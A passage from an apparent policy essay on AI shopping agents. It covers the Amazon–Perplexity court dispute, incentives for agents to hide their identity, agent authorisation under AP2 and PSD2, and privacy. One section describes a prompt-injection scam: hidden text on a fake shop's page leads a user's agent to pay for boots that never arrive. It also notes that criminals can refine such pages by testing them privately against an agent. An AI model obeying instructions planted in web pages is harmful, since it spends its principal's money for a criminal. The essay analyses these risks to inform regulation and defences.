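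The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but the customer's computer sends every request to Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using Comet as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, as the lawyer Kieran McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

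The ruling is narrow and concerned a preliminary order and two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian. Cooley notes that a court might rule differently on a more autonomous agent, or on one whose company's servers contact the website directly. This gives developers a reason to route agents through the customer's own computer, where websites have the most trouble telling the agent from the customer. The legal test therefore works against identifying agents, although the court did not intend that.

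The court also said Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Amazon's terms already make customers responsible for everything that happens under their password, so a customer whose agent hides its identity may be the one in breach, probably without knowing it.

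On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law and technical blocking. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. Since the ruling depended on what those servers do, new facts about them could change the outcome.

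Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses passwords from secure storage but cannot see them. A website cannot tell which company is right about the passwords, because its logs show a correct password either way.

### Why an honest agent might hide

Amazon's terms allow it to refuse any agent, including one that identifies itself properly. An agent's developer then has a choice. Let V be the developer's profit from a completed purchase, b the chance that the site refuses an identified agent, q the chance that it detects a hidden one, and F the penalty on detection. Identifying the agent earns (1 − b)V on average, and hiding it earns (1 − q)V − qF. Identification pays only if

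b < q(1 + F / V)

Suppose the site detects half of the hidden agents and there is no penalty for being caught. A developer gains by identifying its agent if the site refuses fewer than half of the identified agents. If the site refuses all of them, the developer gains by identifying its agent only if being caught carries a penalty larger than the profit from a purchase.

In this respect, the present rules for agents work in the opposite way to the liability shift in card payments. A shop that uses 3-D Secure is rewarded because it usually passes the fraud loss to the bank, whereas an agent that identifies itself to an unwilling shop gets blocked. The model leaves out reputation and future business, which matter more to Meta than to an unknown developer. Amazon also recognised Muse without its cooperation, so q is probably high for a famous company's agent and lower for a small one's. A rule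 that relies on detection would therefore catch the agents that are easiest to hold responsible anyway.

### When somebody deceives the agent

An agent with a valid signature, a genuine principal and clear permission can still make a bad purchase, because it may follow instructions hidden in the web pages it reads, such as white text on a white background. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

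A criminal could open an online shop with a genuine payment account and list walking boots at €115, with hidden text on the page claiming that every other shop has recalled the model for safety reasons. The Ghent man's agent acts on this claim and buys the boots. The shop signs the basket, the agent signs the payment, and the credential provider confirms that €115 is within the €120 limit. The boots never arrive, even though every check worked correctly, as it did for the man in Lille who approved a payment for the fake bank adviser. In British terms, the criminal is a malicious payee.

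The AP2 specification requires signatures and limits because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. These requirements reduce the harm from each deception. The man can lose at most €120, while a fake adviser might take his savings. A list of approved shops would have prevented the fraud, but it would also have ruled out a bargain from a shop he had never heard of.

The number of victims may grow even if each loses less. A fake adviser who spends 20 minutes on each call and persuades one customer in 50 needs nearly 17 hours of calls for each victim. A deceptive web page costs the same whether ten or ten thousand agents read it. If 1 per cent of ten thousand agents buy the boots, the criminal takes €11,500. Osborne Clarke also expects that payers may face a greater risk of deception once they delegate payments.

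Agents could resist some fraud better than people do. An agent does not panic when a caller says its account is under attack, and it can check a shop's age and registration before every purchase, which few people do. A developer who finds a weakness can also fix it for all users at once. But a criminal can buy the same agent and privately test pages on it until one works, which a fraudster cannot do with a particular person. Settling the question would require comparing the losses of people who shop through agents with those of similar people who shop themselves, which nobody has done.

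Criminals can also deceive a customer who is setting an agent's limits. A fake adviser might tell the customer to authorise a "security agent" to move up to €5,000 over the coming week. That one approval would allow many payments, and the customer would not see the amount of each before it was made. The trusted-payee list has a similar weakness for credit transfers.

It is unclear who would bear the loss. The man in Ghent agreed to the limits, so his bank could argue that he authorised any purchase within them and is not owed the immediate refund that PSD2 requires for unauthorised payments. Pinsent Masons therefore expects new rules on consent and liability. Making agent providers share the loss would give them a reason to protect their agents against hidden instructions, just as Britain's reimbursement scheme gave receiving banks a reason to look for criminals' accounts.

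### Agents that escape the rules

A criminal can run an open model on a private computer, give it a stolen password and send it through an ordinary browser. Such an agent will not sign anything, and it will look like a customer to the website.

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 logins a day, of which 8,450 come from people, 1,500 from honest agents and 50 from criminals' agents. If a mandate makes every honest agent sign its requests, the shop can set those 1,500 aside. The criminals' share of the remaining logins rises from 0.50 to 0.59 per cent, which hardly helps the shop find them. Nor can the shop refuse all unsigned logins, because nearly all of them come from people, who have no signature to show. French phone operators, by contrast, can cut off calls that fail authentication because every genuine call can carry a valid number.

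Attaching the check to the action avoids this difficulty. A shop or bank can require the principal's approval for a payment, a refund to a new card or a change of delivery address, whether a person or a program sends the request. The thief's program then needs the customer's phone as well as the password. SCA already works this way for payments, so the airline in the earlier example could learn more from it than from a register of agents. For low-risk actions, such as looking up prices, the airline may not need to know anything about the sender.

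Regulators would need to monitor any exemption from an agent mandate, as with exemptions from SCA, because criminals could exploit it. Exempting small developers might be reasonable, for example, but a criminal could then pose as one. Thieves already seek out shops that skip SCA, and agents would make the search easier. An agent with a stolen card can test hundreds of shops and move on automatically, where a person has to try them one by one. Meta's software similarly moved advertisements to countries that did not require verification.

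European payment statistics would not currently show any of this, because they do not separate payments made by agents from payments made by people. Unless regulators add this distinction before a mandate takes effect, they will have no earlier rate for comparison.

### Who decides which agents may enter

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can decline to work with. It argues that companies that buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a seller's choice about whether to work with them. According to Jones Day, Perplexity told the court that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both accounts can be true. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the sponsored results that earn Amazon money, and Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s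 Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics fear identification rules will protect incumbents.

The court gave little weight to the harm Amazon described. According to Cooley, the court found the claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The court was judging the evidence in one case, and a better documented security problem could lead to a different result.

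Registries create a similar risk. If most shops accept only agents on Visa's list, a small developer needs Visa's approval to compete, and a volunteer who builds an agent for blind shoppers might need it too. AP2's list of trusted agent providers also raises the question of who decides which providers to admit. The risk is smaller where several lists compete, but shops would then have to support them all.

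European payment law already separates identification from the power to refuse. PSD2 lets licensed firms start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. The firm must identify itself to the bank each time, and the bank may deny access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use. Under a comparable rule for agents, Amazon would know that Muse was shopping for a customer but would need a reason to turn it away. Meta would then gain much less from hiding, since b in the formula above would be small. However, shops would lose some control over their own websites, and the law has not generally required them to open those sites to rivals' software, as it requires banks to open accounts.

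Identification can also reduce the privacy of the person an agent acts for. When thousands of users share a signing key, a signature reveals only which company's agent is visiting. But a person who runs an agent at home with a personal key would show the same key to every website, and the websites could combine their records of the visits. Visa's scheme can also tell a shop that the person behind an agent already has an account there, which is useful at checkout but unwelcome to someone only comparing prices.

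Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity on the hacking question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief with Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Those arguments are about who can be liable for hacking and do not settle whether agents should have to sign their requests.

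AP2's rule that only the necessary limits be revealed shows that an agent's authority can be proved without disclosing everything. A shop selling boots needs a delivery address and confirmation that someone with a valid means of payment approved the purchase, but it does not need to know what else the agent bought. The credential provider, however, sees the payments at every shop, so privacy depends on what that company may keep and for how long.
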